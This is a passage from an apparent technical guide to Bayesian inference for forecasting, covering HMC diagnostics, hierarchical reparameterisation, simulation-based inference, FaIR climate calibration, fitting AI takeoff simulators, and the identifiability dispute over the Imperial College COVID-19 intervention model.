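Stan normally runs several chains, which are separate sequences of draws from different starting points. The standard convergence measure, R-hat, compares them:

R-hat = √(V/W),

where W is the average variance within a chain and V is an estimate of the variance over all chains together. It approaches 1 as the chains come to agree. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, showed that the traditional version missed obvious failures. In 1,000 simulated runs it failed to flag a chain with a third of the variance of the other three. Their version replaces the draws with their ranks, converted to a normal scale, so that extreme values can't hide a disagreement. It also repeats the calculation on each draw's distance from the median, which reveals chains with different spreads.

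They also lowered the R-hat threshold from 1.1 to 1.01. With four long chains, one could be about a posterior standard deviation away from the rest and still pass at 1.1. At 1.01, the limit is about 0.3 standard deviations.

The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated ones. For N draws it is

ESS = N/(1 + 2Σρₗ),

where ρₗ is the correlation between draws l steps apart. Bulk ESS describes the centre of the distribution. Tail ESS is the smaller of the values for the 5% and 95% points, which are the ends of a 90% interval. Vehtari and colleagues recommend at least four chains and an ESS above 400. Even 400 leaves some error in the tails. In the toy model, the exact late end of the 90% interval for a 167-hour horizon is September 2028, but a run with a tail ESS of 400 could put it anywhere from mid-August to early December.

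The other three warnings are specific to HMC. Divergences are a sign that the surface curves too sharply for the step size. Tree depth counts the doublings in a NUTS path, and Stan stops at 10 by default, or 1,023 steps. The energy diagnostic, E-BFMI, checks whether the random pushes are strong enough to move the ball between low and high energies:

E-BFMI = Σ(Eₙ − Eₙ₋₁)²/Σ(Eₙ − Ē)²,

where Eₙ is the energy at draw n and Ē is the average.

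| Diagnostic | Threshold | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-normalised R-hat | Below 1.01 | A region that no chain has entered |
| Bulk ESS | Above 400 | Poor sampling of the tails |
| Tail ESS | Above 400 | Points beyond the 5% and 95% marks; modes that no chain found |
| Divergences | None | Narrow regions that no path came near |
| Tree depth | Few or no paths at the limit | Bias, since it mainly measures wasted effort |
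| E-BFMI | Above 0.3 | Sharp curvature; the cut-off is a rule of thumb |

Betancourt calls the divergence and energy checks necessary but not sufficient. A failed check is a reason to distrust the draws, but passing every check doesn't prove that the chains have explored the whole posterior.

### Neal's funnel

Hierarchical models are where HMC most often fails. The standard example, from the statistician Radford Neal, has two unknowns:

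v ~ Normal(0, 3), x ~ Normal(0, e^(v/2)).

Plotted together, v and x form a funnel. The standard deviation of x is about 20 when v is 6 and 0.05 when v is −6, so no single step size suits both ends. If ε is 1, paths become unstable wherever the standard deviation of x is below 0.5, a region that holds about a third of the probability. Reducing ε to 0.1 shrinks the unstable region to about 2% of the probability, but the steps are then tiny compared with the width of the wide end.

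Betancourt and Girolami (2013) describe a second difficulty in *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models*. A push can change the log density along a path by only about half the number of parameters. In a funnel with 100 x's, that is about 50, but the log density differs by about 600 between v = −6 and v = 6, so the ball would need at least a dozen pushes to get from one end to the other, even with a perfect step size.

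The same funnel appears whenever a model estimates the spread of a group from little data. In the earlier example of five success-curve slopes, the estimate of τ, the spread of the true slopes, was 0.17, but a wide range of values fits the data. With a flat prior on the average slope, the five estimates are 43% as probable at τ = 0 as at the best value of τ, and 17% as probable at τ = 0.5. The true slopes must be almost identical when τ is near zero, which is the neck of the funnel, but they can be far apart when τ is 0.5. With hundreds of AI models, the data would narrow the range of τ, and the sampler would only have to explore a short section of the funnel.

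The usual remedy is to rewrite the model without changing its meaning. In the centred form, the program samples each slope directly. In the non-centred form, it samples a standardised deviation z and calculates the slope from it:

```
parameters {
  real mu;
  real<lower=0> tau;
  vector[5] z;
}
transformed parameters {
  vector[5] beta = mu + tau * z;
}
model {
  z ~ normal(0, 1);
  estimate ~ normal(beta, 0.15);
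}
```

The slopes still have a Normal(mu, tau) distribution, but z has the same spread whatever tau is, so the prior no longer has a funnel. *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2022) notes that the rewritten program is longer and harder to read, but that the change can be vital when data are scarce.

### Eight schools

The best-known real example comes from a study of coaching programmes in eight American schools, which estimated each programme's effect on test scores, with a standard error. The eight estimates have a variance of 109, less than the variance of about 166 expected from their standard errors alone. The programmes may therefore be equally effective, and the posterior for τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, includes values close to zero.

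Vehtari and colleagues fitted both forms in Stan, using four chains of 1,000 draws and cautious sampler settings. The centred form produced many divergences, mostly at small values of τ. With 4,000 draws in total, the bulk ESS for τ was 67 and the tail ESS was 82. One chain never reached the smallest values, while another got stuck there for too long. The non-centred form gave no warnings, and every ESS was above 400.

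A run that misses small values of τ makes the groups look more different than they are, so the model pools too little and overestimates the best group. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida (2026) warn in *Sampling the Funnel* that a chain confined to the wide part of the funnel, where τ is large, can look healthy on a plot of its draws.

Betancourt and Girolami measured the difference in speed on simulated data with 800 groups, where τ was 3 and the measurement error was 10. The table gives the seconds of computation per effective draw. The Gibbs sampler is an older method that updates parameters in turn rather than all at once.

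| Sampler | Centred | Non-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Random-walk Metropolis | 1,220 | 1.44 |
| Gibbs | 297 | 1.95 |
| HMC | 16.2 | 0.029 |

Rewriting the model made HMC about 550 times faster, a much bigger gain than switching from Metropolis to HMC within either form.

### When the centred form is better

The non-centred form works badly when each group has plenty of data. The data then determine each slope beta almost exactly, and since z = (beta − mu)/tau, any change in tau forces every z to change, so the funnel reappears in the new variables. Betancourt and Girolami add that when the centred form is best, there is often so much data that the model hardly needs partial pooling.

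Whether the centred or non-centred form works better depends on the fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) from the pooling formula, where s is a group's standard error. The centred form works better when the fraction is near 1 and the data dominate, and the non-centred form works better when it is near 0 and the prior dominates.

A model of growth rates at different AI developers would have groups of both kinds. Suppose true growth rates differ between developers by τ = 0.5 doublings a year, and each measured horizon has an error of 0.5 doublings. A developer with eight releases spread evenly over three years has a standard error of 0.18 and a fraction of 0.89. A newcomer with two releases half a year apart has a standard error of 1.4 and a fraction of 0.11. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida say that neither form is adequate on its own in such a case. In Stan, the modeller can use the centred form for the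 first developer and the non-centred form for the second in the same program.

With only four or five developers, τ would remain very uncertain, and the posterior would probably extend into the neck of the funnel. The problem is even clearer for the slopes of METR's success curves, because METR's held-out tests suggested a τ close to zero, where a centred fit samples worst.

Moss's joint model also has groups of both kinds, because the results tightly constrain the difficulty of a task that only some AI models solve, but not of one that they all fail.

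If divergences are rare, a smaller step size may remove them. Betancourt and Girolami recommend reducing it until the estimates stop changing, and always running at least one extra chain with a smaller step size. If the divergences persist, Betancourt advises rewriting the model or using stronger priors. A stronger prior on τ is often reasonable with five groups, but unlike the non-centred form, it changes the model.

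### Failures that leave no warning

A posterior can have several peaks, or modes. A trend with one break might fit equally well with the break in early 2024 or in mid-2025, and a chain that starts near one date may never cross to the other. Chains in different modes produce a high R-hat and an ESS close to the number of modes. But if only 20% of starting points lead to a mode, four chains will all miss it 41% of the time, and every diagnostic will look normal. When the chains do find both modes, the share of chains in each depends on where they started, not on how probable the modes are.

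A weakly identified curve gives the posterior a long ridge instead of separate peaks. Well before its inflection point, an S-curve with ceiling L, growth rate k and inflection date m is almost the same as L × e^(k(t − m)). If the horizon doubles every four months, a ceiling ten times higher with an inflection 1.1 years later fits the early data about equally well. With loose priors, the ridge can be so long that the sampler's paths reach the tree-depth limit. Tighter priors remove the tree-depth warnings, but the posterior ceiling then comes mostly from the prior, like Moss's singularity date. Comparing the posterior with the prior reveals this problem, but the sampler's diagnostics can't.

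The diagnostics also cannot show that the model is right. HMC would sample the toy model almost perfectly whether its starting horizon was fixed or uncertain. Both versions would pass every check in the table, but their median dates for a 167-hour horizon are five months apart.

### Faster and rougher engines

Variational inference uses optimisation instead of sampling to find the member of a simple family of distributions, usually normal ones, that is closest to the posterior. The simplest version, called mean-field, treats the parameters as independent. In the toy model with an uncertain start, mean-field variational inference would get the average growth rate right but give a standard deviation of 0.40 instead of 0.49. The model that takes the start as known also gives 0.40, so the approximation discards the uncertainty that the extra parameter was meant to add.

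Adding correlations to the normal distribution would fix this example but not a funnel. *Model-Informed Flows for Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows a correlated normal failing to match a funnel's shape. It explains that the non-centred form helps here too, because the standardised variables stay close to normal when the data are weak.

Pathfinder runs an optimiser towards the peak of the posterior, builds a normal approximation at each point along the way and draws from the best one. Lu Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it in 2021, reported draws about as good as those from short HMC runs, with 10 to 100 times fewer evaluations of the density and its gradient. This makes it useful for trying out a model or finding starting points for HMC. The draws come from a normal approximation, so they aren't reliable for the tails of a forecast.

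Normalising flows are flexible, invertible transformations learned from the posterior. HMC then runs in the transformed space, where the surface should be closer to a simple bowl. The flow does automatically what the non-centred form does by hand, and the 550-fold gain above shows how much a good transformation can help. However, training the flow takes extra computation, and for a small trend model the hand-written version takes three extra lines.

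Riemannian HMC changes the sampler instead of the variables. It lets the scale of the pushes vary with position to suit both the neck and the mouth of the funnel. *Adaptive Riemannian Manifold Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Hierarchical Metric* (2026) discusses how a suitable scale produces the same motion as the non-centred form. But each step takes much more computation. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida also review samplers that keep part of the old momentum between draws, and caution that the usual ESS formula assumes a symmetry that these samplers lack. Claims about their effective draws per second therefore need extra care.

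Graphics processors (GPUs) can run thousands of chains at once, but each chain needs its own warm-up. With a warm-up of 1,000 iterations, one chain takes 2,000 iterations to produce 1,000 draws. A thousand chains that each keep one draw take 1,001 iterations each, so on equally fast hardware the run time only halves. Larger time savings have to come from a shorter warm-up or from faster gradients on large data sets, and METR's record, with a few dozen AI models, is small. R-hat also needs more than one draw per chain. Vehtari and colleagues trust it only when each half of a chain has an ESS of at least 50, which for 1,000 chains means 100,000 effective draws.

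## Fitting simulators that have no usable likelihood

Every sampler in the previous section needs a formula for the probability of the observed data at each parameter value. Many scientific models are simulators without such a formula. A program that simulates an epidemic person by person can produce thousands of possible outbreaks, but nobody can write down the probability that it would produce the observed outbreak.

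The obstacle is the randomness inside each run. If θ stands for the parameters, x for the output and z for all the random events along the way, then

p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz.

The integral covers every sequence of events that could have led to x. *The frontier of simulation-based inference* (Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe, 2019) reviews methods that avoid computing it and only require running the simulator.

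A simulator whose only randomness is in its parameters doesn't have this problem. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), for example, each run draws its parameters from triangular distributions and then follows fixed equations. A forecaster could fit it by assuming that real measurements are normally distributed around the simulated values, which gives an ordinary likelihood. The methods below are for simulators with random events during a run, such as breakthroughs.

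### Approximate Bayesian computation

The oldest of these methods, approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), is the near-miss method from the first section. In its simplest form, it reduces the simulated and real data to a few summary statistics, measures the distance between the two sets of statistics, and keeps the prior draw if that distance is below a tolerance ε.

Summary statistics matter because a simulation almost never matches a long record in every detail. In the toy model of time horizons, only about one run in 12,000 put all four horizons within 10% of METR's values. The forecaster can instead compare one number, the growth rate that best fits the four horizons. It was 3.53 doublings a year in the real data, and about one run in 110 came within 0.1 of that. The table shows what happens as the tolerance grows. For comparison, the exact posterior has a mean of 2.72 and a standard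 deviation of 0.40.

| Tolerance ε, doublings per year | Runs kept | Estimated growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 2.72 ± 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 2.62 ± 0.43 |
| 1 | 17% | 2.41 ± 0.45 |
| No limit | 100% | 1.75 ± 0.60 (the prior) |

A loose tolerance pulls the estimated posterior back towards the prior. A poor summary statistic loses information that extra simulations can't recover. Here, the best-fitting growth rate keeps all the information about g in the four horizons, while their plain average keeps only about 74% of it, measured by precision.

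### Training a network on simulations

Cranmer and colleagues describe three ways to replace the accept-or-reject step with a neural network. All three start by drawing many values of θ from the prior and simulating a data set x from each.

Neural posterior estimation trains a network that takes data x and returns a distribution over the parameters θ. Training raises the probability that the network gives to the θ that produced each simulated x. The forecaster then feeds in the real data to get an approximate posterior.

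Neural likelihood estimation trains a network that takes the parameters θ and returns a distribution over the data x. The forecaster uses this distribution as the missing likelihood, multiplies it by the prior, and samples from the result with an algorithm such as HMC.

Neural ratio estimation trains a classifier to tell real pairs of θ and x from shuffled pairs, in which the θ and the x come from different runs. If d is the probability that the ideal classifier gives to "real pair", then

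d/(1 − d) = p(x | θ)/p(x),

and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior. For the four real horizons in the toy model, the ideal classifier would return 0.90 for a growth rate of 2.95 and 0.077 for a rate of 1.75. These convert to ratios of 9.3 and 0.083. The first is 112 times the second, as the exact likelihood gave in the first section.

Classification is often an easier task for a network than learning a whole distribution. Likelihood and ratio networks let the forecaster change the prior after training, whereas a posterior network is trained for a particular prior. Once trained, any of the three can process new data without new simulations, but ABC has to start again. Sequential versions give up this advantage to concentrate their simulations on parameter values that already look plausible for one data set.

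### Simulation-based calibration

Nobody knows the true posterior for such a simulator, so the forecaster needs an indirect check on the answer. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, use the fact that posteriors averaged over all the data sets a model could produce must add up to the prior. Their procedure, simulation-based calibration (SBC), goes as follows:

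1. Draw a "true" θ from the prior and simulate a data set from it.
2. Run the inference method on that data set and take, say, 99 posterior draws.
3. Count how many of the draws are below the true θ. This is its rank, from 0 to 99.
4. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the method works, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. A ∪ shape means the posteriors are too narrow, because the truth too often falls above or below nearly all the draws. A ∩ shape means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased to one side. One test case isn't enough, since a correct posterior sometimes misses the truth and an incorrect one sometimes includes it. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 repetitions for each bar, so a histogram with 50 bars takes 1,000 fits.

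SBC can take a lot of computation when each fit needs its own simulations. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022), which fits simulated economies, reports that SBC becomes infeasible for large simulators when a classical method estimates the likelihood by smoothing simulated output. With a trained posterior network, the 1,000 fits take little computation.

SBC can also miss failures. A method that ignored the data and always returned the prior would give a flat histogram. And if the prior is wide, most of the test cases look nothing like the real data, so *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) checks the inference conditional on the data already observed.

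Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, measured how often intervals with a stated probability contained the true parameters in seven test problems, including particle collisions and gravitational waves. Every method they tried, including ABC, could produce overconfident posteriors. For example, if a posterior had the right centre but 70% of the right width, its 90% intervals would contain the truth only 75% of the time.

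Hermans and colleagues argue that an interval that is too narrow does more harm in science than one that is too wide, because it rules out values that may be true. They found that averaging the posteriors of several networks helped. Averaging widens the result wherever the networks disagree. For example, averaging two posteriors that each have a standard deviation of 0.30 and whose means are 0.4 apart gives a posterior with a standard deviation of 0.36.

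### When no parameter setting fits

All these checks use data from the simulator itself, so a method can pass them even if the simulator describes the world badly. If no value of θ can reproduce the record, an exact method's answer is wrong but still has a clear meaning, because with enough data the method converges on the parameter values whose predictions are closest to reality. The toy model would do this if growth were accelerating.

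Neural networks are less predictable here, because their training data included nothing like the real record. The practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) says that they can behave erratically and return posteriors that reflect neither the simulator nor the truth. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on simulated storm surges. When applied to a rare Category 5 hurricane, it can confidently infer parameters that underestimate the peak surge, with no warning to the user. ABC with a fixed tolerance does give a warning, because it accepts few runs or none, but ABC that always keeps the closest 1% of runs does not. A prior predictive check against the real data catches many of these cases before any fitting.

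Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a more general remedy in 2001, which is to include the simulator's error in the model. In a slightly simplified form,

y(t) = η(t, θ) + δ(t) + ε(t),

where y is the measurement, η the simulator's output, ε the measurement noise and δ the discrepancy, an unknown smooth curve for what the simulator gets wrong even at its best parameter values. They gave δ a Gaussian process prior, which is a distribution over smooth curves. The toy model has already had a crude version. Letting its starting horizon vary adds the same unknown amount to all four predictions, which lowered the estimated growth rate and widened its spread.

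Adding the discrepancy term δ usually makes parameter estimates less confident, but the data alone can't distinguish simulator error from a wrong θ. Both can explain the same mismatch, so how much is attributed to each depends on the prior for δ. The term also does little to improve long forecasts, because far beyond the last measurement a typical Gaussian process returns to its prior mean, usually zero, and the central forecast is again the simulator's own.

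### How climate scientists fit FaIR

FaIR is a simple climate model that computes global temperature over time from emissions. It can simulate up to thousands of years per second, while full Earth system models simulate a few years per day. Smith, Cummins and colleagues (2024), in *fair-calibrate v1.4.1*, describe how they fit FaIR. Climate scientists call this fitting "calibration", a term that in forecasting usually means the match between stated probabilities and outcomes.

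The priors for 45 parameters were based on Earth system models and on ranges assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). FaIR was then run with 1.6 million parameter sets drawn from these priors, with random year-to-year variation in the weather included in each run.

| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Prior ensemble | 1,600,000 |
| Typical gap from observed temperatures, 1850–2022, at most 0.17 °C | 224,342 |
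| Effective sample size after reweighting | 4,356 |
| Final ensemble | 841 |

The temperature filter is ABC, with the root-mean-square gap as the distance and 0.17 °C as the tolerance. It rejected 86% of the runs. Smith and colleagues call the tolerance "somewhat arbitrary" but chose it to match the uncertainty in present-day warming. It was previously 0.16 °C (the project's *FaIR calibration data*) and is 0.19 °C in version 1.6.0 (the newer *fair calibration data*).

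They then reweighted the surviving runs to match eight target distributions at once. Three come from observations of recent warming, the heat the Earth has absorbed and the concentration of carbon dioxide. The other five are IPCC assessments of quantities such as how strongly aerosols cool the planet and climate sensitivity, which is how far temperatures would eventually rise if carbon dioxide doubled. Finally, they drew 841 runs with probability proportional to the weights.

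The prior for climate sensitivity reached about 13 °C, while the final ensemble has a 90% interval of 2.0 to 5.0 °C. A substantial part of the prior lay above that interval, since 12 of the 49 Earth system models it was built from, listed in Smith (2024), *Supplement of fair-calibrate v1.4.1*, have a sensitivity above 5 °C. Most of the unfiltered runs clearly contradicted the temperature record. Smith and colleagues plot how far projected warming narrowed but don't give the prior range as numbers. They report that the temperature filter caused most of the narrowing of the 90% range, and that reweighting then removed much of the extreme hot and cold tails. In a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario, the final ensemble projects 1.1 to 2.7 °C of further warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100.

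Part of this narrowing comes from expert judgment. The target for climate sensitivity is the IPCC's range of 2 to 5 °C, so the close match shows only that the reweighting worked. The IPCC based that range partly on historical warming, which the filter had already used, so the method probably counts some of that evidence twice.

The filter also favours runs with little random variation. A run with the right parameters but large random swings rarely has warm and cold years that line up with the observed ones, so its distance from the data is large. A summary statistic that ignored the timing of individual years would avoid this.

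Errors in the inputs can also bias the fitted parameters. The best-fitting lifetime of methane in the air in 1750 is 10.0 years with one set of historical emissions and 16.8 years with the updated set. Smith and colleagues think the updated set probably understates methane emissions, and a longer lifetime makes up for the missing gas. Both fits reproduce past concentrations. A discrepancy term is meant to absorb this kind of error.

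### The same steps for an AI takeoff simulator

Nobody appears to have published a fit of an AI takeoff simulator by ABC or neural inference. Users of Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the online version of Davidson's model, enter the parameters by hand. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long a pact to restrain AI could last, sets its parameters to match chosen targets, including a judgment from the AI Futures Project, and calls the result an illustrative scenario. Brendan Halstead's reweighting of AI Futures Model runs, described earlier, has the same form as the reweighting of FaIR, but his targets were his own opinions about the arrival date.

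A FaIR-style fit would draw perhaps a million parameter sets from the existing priors and start each run in 2012, as the AI Futures Model already does. It would reject runs whose past compute and time horizons were far from the historical record, then weight the rest by how well they matched current revenue and coding uplift. The table is a judgment about which parameter estimates each measurement would change.

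| Observable | Would move | Would stay near its prior |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for training and experiments | Past growth in compute | When that growth slows |
| Time horizon | Effective compute needed for the next doubling | The horizon that an Automated Coder needs |
| Coding uplift | Share of coding that AI does today | How quickly AI takes over the rest |
| Revenue of the leading company | The link between ability and income, if the simulator has one | Spending after AI replaces researchers |

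The data would mostly change the forecast date of the first milestone, which depends on growth rates that the record already shows. They would hardly change the forecast of what happens after full automation, because there are no observations yet of AI doing all the research. Sarma and colleagues note that the rate and ceiling of research automation in Davidson's model are uncertain and dominate its output. *Agreements Have a Clock* reports that the AI Futures Model's published forecasts for the takeoff period have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Fitting the model to data up to 2026 would probably leave most of that spread. Data constrain FaIR's forecasts more, since the parameters that control future warming also shaped the warming since 1850.

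The data would update some parameters indirectly. If compute grew more slowly than forecast but horizons rose as forecast, the surviving runs would be those with faster algorithmic progress. This inference works only if the simulator and the data define compute in the same way. Whitfill and colleagues related horizons to compute for small open models, then repeated the analysis using the compute an efficiently trained model would have needed to reach the same loss (error in predicting text).

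The number of runs shouldn't be an obstacle. If the data constrain four independent quantities three times as precisely as the prior does, and each true value is one prior standard deviation from the prior's centre, the formula for importance weighting gives about 150 draws per effective draw. At that rate, 1.6 million runs would leave about 10,500 effective draws. Parameters that the data don't constrain don't increase the number of runs needed, which is why FaIR's 45 parameters were manageable.

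The error terms would be harder to set. Estimates of coding uplift in 2026 range from 1.04x to 4x, so a narrow error term on any one estimate would reject good runs because they don't match a bad measurement. The AI Futures Model sets one parameter to reproduce a single estimate of today's uplift, which amounts to a tolerance of zero. A realistic error term on that estimate would widen the forecast before any other data narrowed it.

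## Identifiability: what the Stan models of COVID-19 could and could not show

Even a careful fit can leave the posterior distributions of some parameters almost identical to their priors. A parameter is identifiable if different values of it predict different data, so that enough observations would determine its true value. When two values predict the same data, the observations don't change their relative odds from those in the prior. Epidemiologists argued publicly about this problem in 2020, after a Stan model had estimated which government measures slowed COVID-19.

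### Precise, converged and still undetermined

Identifiability is different from precision, which is how narrow the posterior is, and from convergence, which is whether the sampler has drawn from the posterior correctly. An invented example separates them. Suppose a government closes schools and orders people to stay at home on the same day, and the reproduction number R (the average number of people whom each infected person infects) falls by 82%. If each measure multiplies R by exp(−α), the data determine only the total,

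α₁ + α₂ = −ln(1 − 0.82) ≈ 1.7.

The table assumes that the data determine this total with a standard error of 0.1. It shows the estimated reduction in R from each measure, with 95% intervals, under three pairs of priors.

| Prior for school closure (α₁) | Prior for stay-at-home order (α₂) | Effect of school closure | Effect of stay-at-home order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal(0, 1) | Normal(0, 1) | 57% (−72% to 89%) | 57% (−72% to 89%) |
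| Normal(0, 0.1) | Normal(0, 1) | 2% (−20% to 19%) | 81% (75% to 86%) |
| Normal(0, 1) | Normal(0, 0.1) | 81% (75% to 86%) | 2% (−20% to 19%) |

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would sample all three posteriors without a warning. The data are the same in every row, so the precision of the estimate for the more effective measure in the last two rows comes from the modeller's confidence that the other measure does little.

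### Working backwards from deaths

*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) presented the Imperial College London model at the centre of the argument. The model used daily deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020 to estimate how quickly the virus had been spreading several weeks earlier. It used deaths rather than confirmed cases because countries detected different shares of their infections, and those shares changed as testing expanded.

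Infections follow the renewal equation, which calculates today's infections from those of previous days:

c_t = S_t R_t Σ_{τ<t} c_τ g_{t−τ}.

Here c_t is the number of people infected on day t, S_t is the share of the population still susceptible, and g_s is the share of a person's onward infections that happen s days after that person caught the virus. The April technical description, *Estimating the number of infections and the impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020), gave g a mean of 6.5 days. Infections then double about every 2.6 days at R = 3.8, the average starting value in the *Nature* paper, and halve about every 12 days at R = 0.66, the average in early May.

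Expected deaths are a delayed and much smaller copy of infections:

d_t = f Σ_{τ<t} c_τ π_{t−τ},

where f is the share of infected people who die and π_s is the probability that a fatal infection ends in death s days later. The delay averages about 23 days, with a standard deviation of 9. Reported deaths scatter around d_t according to a negative binomial distribution, which allows more noise than simple counting would.

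The reproduction number can change only on the day a measure starts:

R_{t,m} = R_{0,m} exp(−Σ_k α_k I_{k,t,m} − β_m L_{t,m}).

I_k switches from 0 to 1 when measure k begins in country m. The effects α_k are the same in every country, but each country has its own starting value R₀ and a partially pooled extra term β. L indicates the lockdown in the April description and the last measure each country introduced in the *Nature* version.

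The prior on the effects is the same for every measure, but it favours answers in which one measure accounts for most of the total reduction in R. It makes every total reduction about equally likely and gives each measure a 48% chance of having no benefit. The total is the sum of six gamma-distributed effects with a shape of 1/6. Given any total, and ignoring a tiny shift in the prior, there is an 82% probability that a single effect accounts for more than half of it. That probability would be 19% if every way of dividing the total were equally likely.

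### What Flaxman and colleagues concluded

Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdown had reduced R by 81% (95% interval 75% to 87%) and that the measures together had prevented 3.1 million deaths (2.8 to 3.5 million). They put the probability that R had fallen below 1 at 99.9% across all 11 countries. They said the effect of lockdown was identifiable but the effects of the other measures were not, because most governments had introduced several measures within days of each other.

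Taken at face value, the averages imply that the other measures did almost nothing. R fell by 82% in total and the reductions multiply, so if lockdown cut R by 81%, closing schools, banning events, isolating the sick and encouraging distancing together cut it by about 5%.

The death counts contain good information about when transmission fell, because at the initial growth rate a three-day delay in the drop would have more than doubled infections and subsequent deaths. They contain much less information about why it fell.

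### Sweden's last measure

Sweden had no lockdown, yet its deaths also declined. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran the published code to see how the model accounted for this. The model estimated that banning public events, the last intervention in Sweden, reduced R by 71% there but by less than 2% on average in the other ten countries.

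The difference comes from Sweden's own term, β. The model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, where β has to be about 1.2 to turn a 2% reduction into a 71% one. The other countries' terms ranged from about −0.17 to 0.27. Sweden's term is more than four times as large as any other, which suggests that the model is missing something about Sweden, but a plot of the shared effects alone doesn't show this. When Soltesz and colleagues attached the country-specific term to lockdown instead, as an earlier version of the model had done, Sweden lost its adjustment and the shared estimates changed markedly.

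They then varied the dates of the Swedish measures, using definitions from different versions of the Imperial code. Sweden had moved high schools and universities online but kept primary schools open, so it was debatable whether it had closed its schools. It had banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either date could count as the start of the ban.

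| School closure in Sweden | Events ban in Sweden | Last measure, which gets most of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March | 29 March | Events ban |
| 18 March | 12 March | School closure |
| None | 12 March | Encouraging social distancing |

The model attributed most of the fall in R to whichever measure came last, which in the other ten countries was lockdown. Soltesz and colleagues therefore suspect that the long delay from infection to death, combined with data that ended in early May, leads the model to attribute nearly all the reduction to the final measure. They describe the error as "mistaking assumptions for conclusions". They also point out that the model could not predict the effect of the next measure during an outbreak, because nobody knows then which measure will be last.

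### Leaving out countries

In a reply printed with the critique, Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues accepted that Sweden needed a large country-specific term and that they could have stated this more clearly. They also agreed that data from a single country can't separate the effects of the measures. The United Kingdom, for example, introduced its lockdown and its events ban at the same time. Across the separate country fits, the estimated effects of those two measures had a correlation of −0.59, so when one was larger the other tended to be smaller.

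They argued that the comparison between countries still identifies the effect of lockdown. They refitted the model repeatedly, leaving out one country each time. The estimates depended heavily on whether Sweden was included when the model assumed identical effects in every country. They were stable when the model had country-specific terms, including in a new version that partially pooled every measure and gave no special role to the last one. The probability that lockdown was the most effective measure was 76% with identical effects, 96% when they averaged the separate country fits, and 100% in the two partially pooled versions.

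The version that pools every measure is a good response to the criticism that the last-measure term created the result. Leaving out one country is a weaker test because lockdown came last in ten of the 11, so at least nine of the remaining ten still have lockdown last.

In the reply, Flaxman and colleagues also simulated epidemics with the real dates, giving one measure an average effect of 59% and the others 5%. They added an influence on transmission that the model had no information about, such as spontaneous caution, starting at a random time. The model still recovered the right effects in 20 simulations of each setting.

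The random timing makes this test too easy. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) explain in *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?* that an unrecorded influence mostly ends up as noise if its timing is unrelated to the measures. If it tends to coincide with a measure, the model may attribute the influence's effect to that measure. People probably became more careful in the same weeks of March in which governments acted, so starting the unrecorded influence then would have made the test harder and more realistic. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that recovering a known signal doesn't rule out other explanations of the real data.

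### Mobility as the explanation

Vincent Chin, John Ioannidis and colleagues tested another explanation in 2021. *State-level tracking of COVID-19 in the United States* describes a second model by the Imperial team, in which transmission depends on mobility data from companies such as Google. Chin and colleagues applied both approaches to 14 European countries. The date-based model again gave lockdown the largest effect in the original 11 countries. The mobility model gave it little or none, because R was already low when most lockdowns began. With a third model, which used both mobility and dates, they found a benefit from banning public events but no consistent effect of lockdown. Bayesian measures of fit favoured the mobility model.

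This overturned the claim that the data had settled the matter, but it doesn't prove that lockdowns were useless. Lockdowns work largely by keeping people at home. A model that includes both mobility and lockdown dates estimates only what lockdown achieved in other ways, so a small effect is unsurprising. The timing of the fall in R is better evidence against the 81% figure. If R had already dropped by the time lockdowns began, a model that allows changes only on listed dates must assign some of the earlier decline to a later date.

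### Three million deaths averted

The estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted comes from comparing the fitted model with one in which R stays at its starting value until May. In the fitted model, about 1% of infected people died. At that rate, the 3.1 million deaths averted and the 129,000 that occurred would together have required roughly 320 million infections in a population of 375 million. About 85% of people would have had to catch the virus within a few months without becoming more cautious.

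Flaxman and colleagues called this scenario illustrative only. They noted that R would have fallen even without government action, which biases their estimate upward, and that overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the death rate, which biases it downward. They still considered the figure plausible. Public use of the figure left out these caveats. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state cited the paper in a legal case as evidence that its policy had saved 120,000 lives, about 1% of the Belgian population.

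Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary with the same title as the original paper, objected that R falls even without interventions as fewer people remain susceptible, and that voluntary changes in behaviour can also lower it. The depletion of susceptible people is a minor issue for the observed epidemic, because only about 4% of the population had been infected by May and the April description of the model already included a term for it. Voluntary behaviour is the serious problem because the model has no term for it.

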